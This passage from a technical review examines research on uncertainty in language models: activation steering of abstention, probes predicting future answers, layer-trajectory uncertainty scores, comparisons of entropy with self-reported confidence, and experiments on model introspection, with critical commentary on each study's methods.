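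Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma 3 27B by steering its activations. They averaged the activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. Steering strongly towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5 percent of questions, and steering strongly towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0 percent. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly, from 59.2 to 53.7 percent.

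This effect is large but hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the direction. To choose it, they defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore represent a preference for answering over abstaining, and changing that preference would change abstention even if the direction were unrelated to confidence in the facts.

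In an additional analysis, a shift in probability between abstaining and the real answers accounts for 67 percent of the effect. But with greedy decoding, the model abstains exactly when abstaining is the most probable option, so this nearly restates the result. A stricter test would use a direction built from the questions without the fifth option.

The abstention results appeared in all four models analysed, which include a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. The researchers left out Llama-3.1-70B, which abstained on only 4 percent of questions. In a later experiment, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. The wording of the instruction strongly affected whether Gemma acted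 on any confidence it had.

### Whether activations anticipate the answer

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) looked in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for signs of answers that the model might still give. It applied Forking Paths Analysis, described earlier, to the model and compared the results with those activations.

In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10 percent profit, and the model must find the percentage profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3 percent profit. The model calculated the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss". At that word, the most likely final answer changed abruptly from a 3 percent profit to a 3 percent loss.

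The researchers tried to steer the model back to the right answer from each point in the response. They took the average activations from 500 responses that ended in the right answer, subtracted the average from 500 that ended in another, and added the difference to the model's activations as it generated text. They measured success as the share of ten steered continuations that reached the right answer, minus that answer's usual probability at that point. Success was fairly high before the word "loss" and close to zero afterwards.

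Across the response, steering success correlated with the target answer's probability at 0.57, both on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation over four problems was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer when it is uncertain about the final answer. The correlation supports the narrower claim that steering towards an answer works better while that answer is still fairly likely. When an answer has a probability of 0.95, the model is not uncertain about it, and steering success by this definition couldn't exceed 0.05.

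The correlation for the book problem may also depend heavily on a single event. Probability and steering success both drop at the word "loss", and this shared drop would produce a correlation across the full set of tokens even if the two were unrelated both before and after it. The team also chose the four problems because the model was uncertain about them, with its most common answer appearing in only four to six of ten samples.

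Their other experiment tested whether a model's activations contain information about its future answers that the text does not. They trained linear probes to predict the distribution of final answers from Llama's activations at each token. For comparison, they ran Gemma-2-2B on the same text and trained probes on its activations to predict Llama's answers. The table shows the average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, on ten algebra problems.

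| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on Gemma's activations, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama's activations, layer 8 | 0.11 |

The probe on Llama's own activations predicted Llama's answers best. But the probe on Gemma's activations achieved about 89 percent of that probe's improvement over always predicting the most common answer, so most of the useful information was available to another model reading the text. The remaining gap could come from information private to Llama, or it could arise because Gemma is smaller and represents the text less fully. Using both models' activations to predict Gemma's answers would help to separate these explanations.

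The study tested the probes on other tokens, apparently from the same responses as the training tokens. Neighbouring tokens usually have almost the same distribution of final answers, which makes prediction easier, so the result doesn't show that a probe would work on a new problem. The study used one model of 3 billion parameters and about ten problems, and is best read as a demonstration of a method. It also doesn't compare the probes with token entropy, so it doesn't show how much they would add.

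### Different paths to the same output

A model's layers can produce the same final probabilities, and so the same entropy, in different ways, as in the earlier example where a late layer suppressed "No". Two 2026 studies tried to predict errors from these differences.

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vector at each layer and the vector at the last layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity was fairly steady in the early layers and then rose quickly when a model was confident, but fluctuated more and rose more slowly when it was uncertain.

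Their method finds a turning point in this curve, at layer $\tau$, and computes two scores. One measures how steady the similarity $s$ was up to that layer. The other is the average rise per layer from there to the last layer, $L$, and is supposed to show how decisively the model settled:

$$\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{l=\tau+1}^{L}(s_l - s_{l-1}) = \frac{1 - s_\tau}{L-\tau}$$

The right-hand side follows because the intermediate terms cancel and the last layer has a similarity of 1 with itself. Once the method has located the turning point, this score does not depend on the path after it. A token whose similarity rises steadily after that point gets the same score as one whose similarity fluctuates, so any information about late hesitation has to come from where the turning point falls.

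The combined scores still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The study covered Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC values for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The middle column uses surprisal per token, averaged over several sampled answers, and the last column gives the best of six alternative methods.

| Questions | Layer scores | Length-normalised entropy | Best alternative |
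|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.720 | 0.760 |
| NewsQA | 0.743 | 0.718 | 0.718 |
| SQuAD | 0.719 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
| Natural Questions | 0.784 | 0.743 | 0.756 |

Bu and colleagues report that their method outperforms strong alternatives by 3 to 8 points, but in this table it outperforms the best alternative for each set of questions by 0.6 to 3.3 points. Their method needs only one pass through the model, though, while the alternatives need several sampled answers.

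Layer scores have some of the same confounds as entropy. The paper shows the most likely token at each layer as a model writes that Puerto Rico was added to the United States. "Rico" appears in early layers, probably because it often follows "Puerto". The word "was" appears only near the end, after several layers that favoured a token starting "beca", presumably for "became". This late change was mostly a choice of phrasing.

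*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (ICML 2026) tracks the updates that each layer adds to the vector and summarises their path with eleven geometric features, such as whether a layer's update opposes the direction of the earlier updates. A linear probe trained on these features was a better guide to which answers to withhold than the top token's probability. Its advantage reached 21 points on a measure that averages the error rate over different shares of questions answered, and was larger for models whose probabilities were less well calibrated.

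That measure depends only on the order in which a method ranks answers. Rescaling the top probabilities to calibrate them better would not change that order, so the path must contain information that the top probability lacks. The probe also had the advantage of training on answers marked right or wrong. Both studies predict errors, but neither tests whether a late change of direction represents competition between two answers.

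### What models report about themselves

Mason and Anand compared entropy with models' own reports of confidence on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned things such as invented people or future events. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. Reported confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36 across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Values below 0.5 mean that the models tended to report more confidence where they should have reported less. Reversing the scores would give 0.64 to 0.72, so the reports did contain information, but they would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

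They also simulated being able to check only some responses. Without checks, 75.8 percent of responses were acceptable. Checking the 20 percent ranked most doubtful by entropy raised this to 86.7 percent. Choosing which responses to check by length raised it to 82.8 percent, so length alone provided much of the gain.

These results show that entropy can help identify unanswerable questions, which is different from detecting whether the model knows it is inventing something. When a model says it doesn't know, entropy can be as low as when it states a familiar fact. On requests for citations, invented references had lower entropy than real ones. The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications generally have higher or lower entropy. Its example responses show higher entropy for fabrications than for a well-known fact, but its summary of the whole set describes fabrications as having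 lower entropy. The signal did transfer to five other models, some much larger, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.88.

The invented citations also weaken Mason and Anand's argument that entropy is hard to fake. A model can evidently produce false text with low entropy without being trained to, and the paper leaves open whether someone could deliberately train a model so that its entropy doesn't track correctness.

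Reported confidence seems to be more useful in stronger models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about each case from many of its responses, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace those responses. In the best models, the stated probability gave over 90 percent of the inferred belief's predictive performance. In weak models, it was a much poorer summary. This is evidence that capable models' statements agree with the rest of their behaviour, but it doesn't show that either matches the activations. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), earlier work found that models' stated probabilities break basic rules of probability theory.

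A model's stated confidence and its output probabilities can also contain different information. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted abstention even after they accounted for output probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. They concluded from the activations just before the answer that both are "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation.

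Whether a model can report its own probabilities is a separate question, which Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested on 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For a given piece of text, they measured a model's preference between two possible next words directly:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \ln P(w_1 \mid \text{text}) - \ln P(w_2 \mid \text{text})$$

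The researchers also asked the model which word was the better continuation, and measured its preference between the replies "1" and "2". A similar experiment used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's.

In the grammar experiment, correlations between the models' replies and their direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. A model's replies predicted its own preferences no better than they predicted the preferences of a copy trained from a different random starting point. The models often answered the questions correctly, so they evidently understood them. Their answers seem to have drawn on general knowledge of language that similar models share.

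This negative result concerns grammar and word choice, in models with no special training for the task. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues reply that the experiment did not control for how similar the two models were initially.

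Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which a report counts if it draws on the model's internal activity at the time to give insight into how the model works. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that this definition is too easy to satisfy, and requires information that an outside observer lacks. In its experiment, models judged the temperature at which they had generated a text, and did no better than chance or than other models judging the same text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that such reports seem to rely on surface cues that anyone can use.

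Temperature is hard for a model to detect, though, because the software applies it after the network has computed the logits. The activations reflect it only through the tokens already sampled. A model could therefore fail this test and still have access to states that its layers compute.

G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Its reports were often correct. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those for a related question. In one case, the model had freely chosen a food to discuss, and the replacement came from a question about haggis. The model then wrongly reported that it hadn't written the opening. They produced this error in all eight topics they tried.

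The model was apparently comparing what it had written with an intention stored while it read the question. An opening on an unexpected topic also raises entropy, so the report and the entropy might both have come from the same signal of surprise. The researchers checked this by splitting the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the directions that track entropy and surprise left the report unchanged, and the other part reproduced the whole effect on the report. In this case, the same mismatch affected the model's report and its entropy through different mechanisms.
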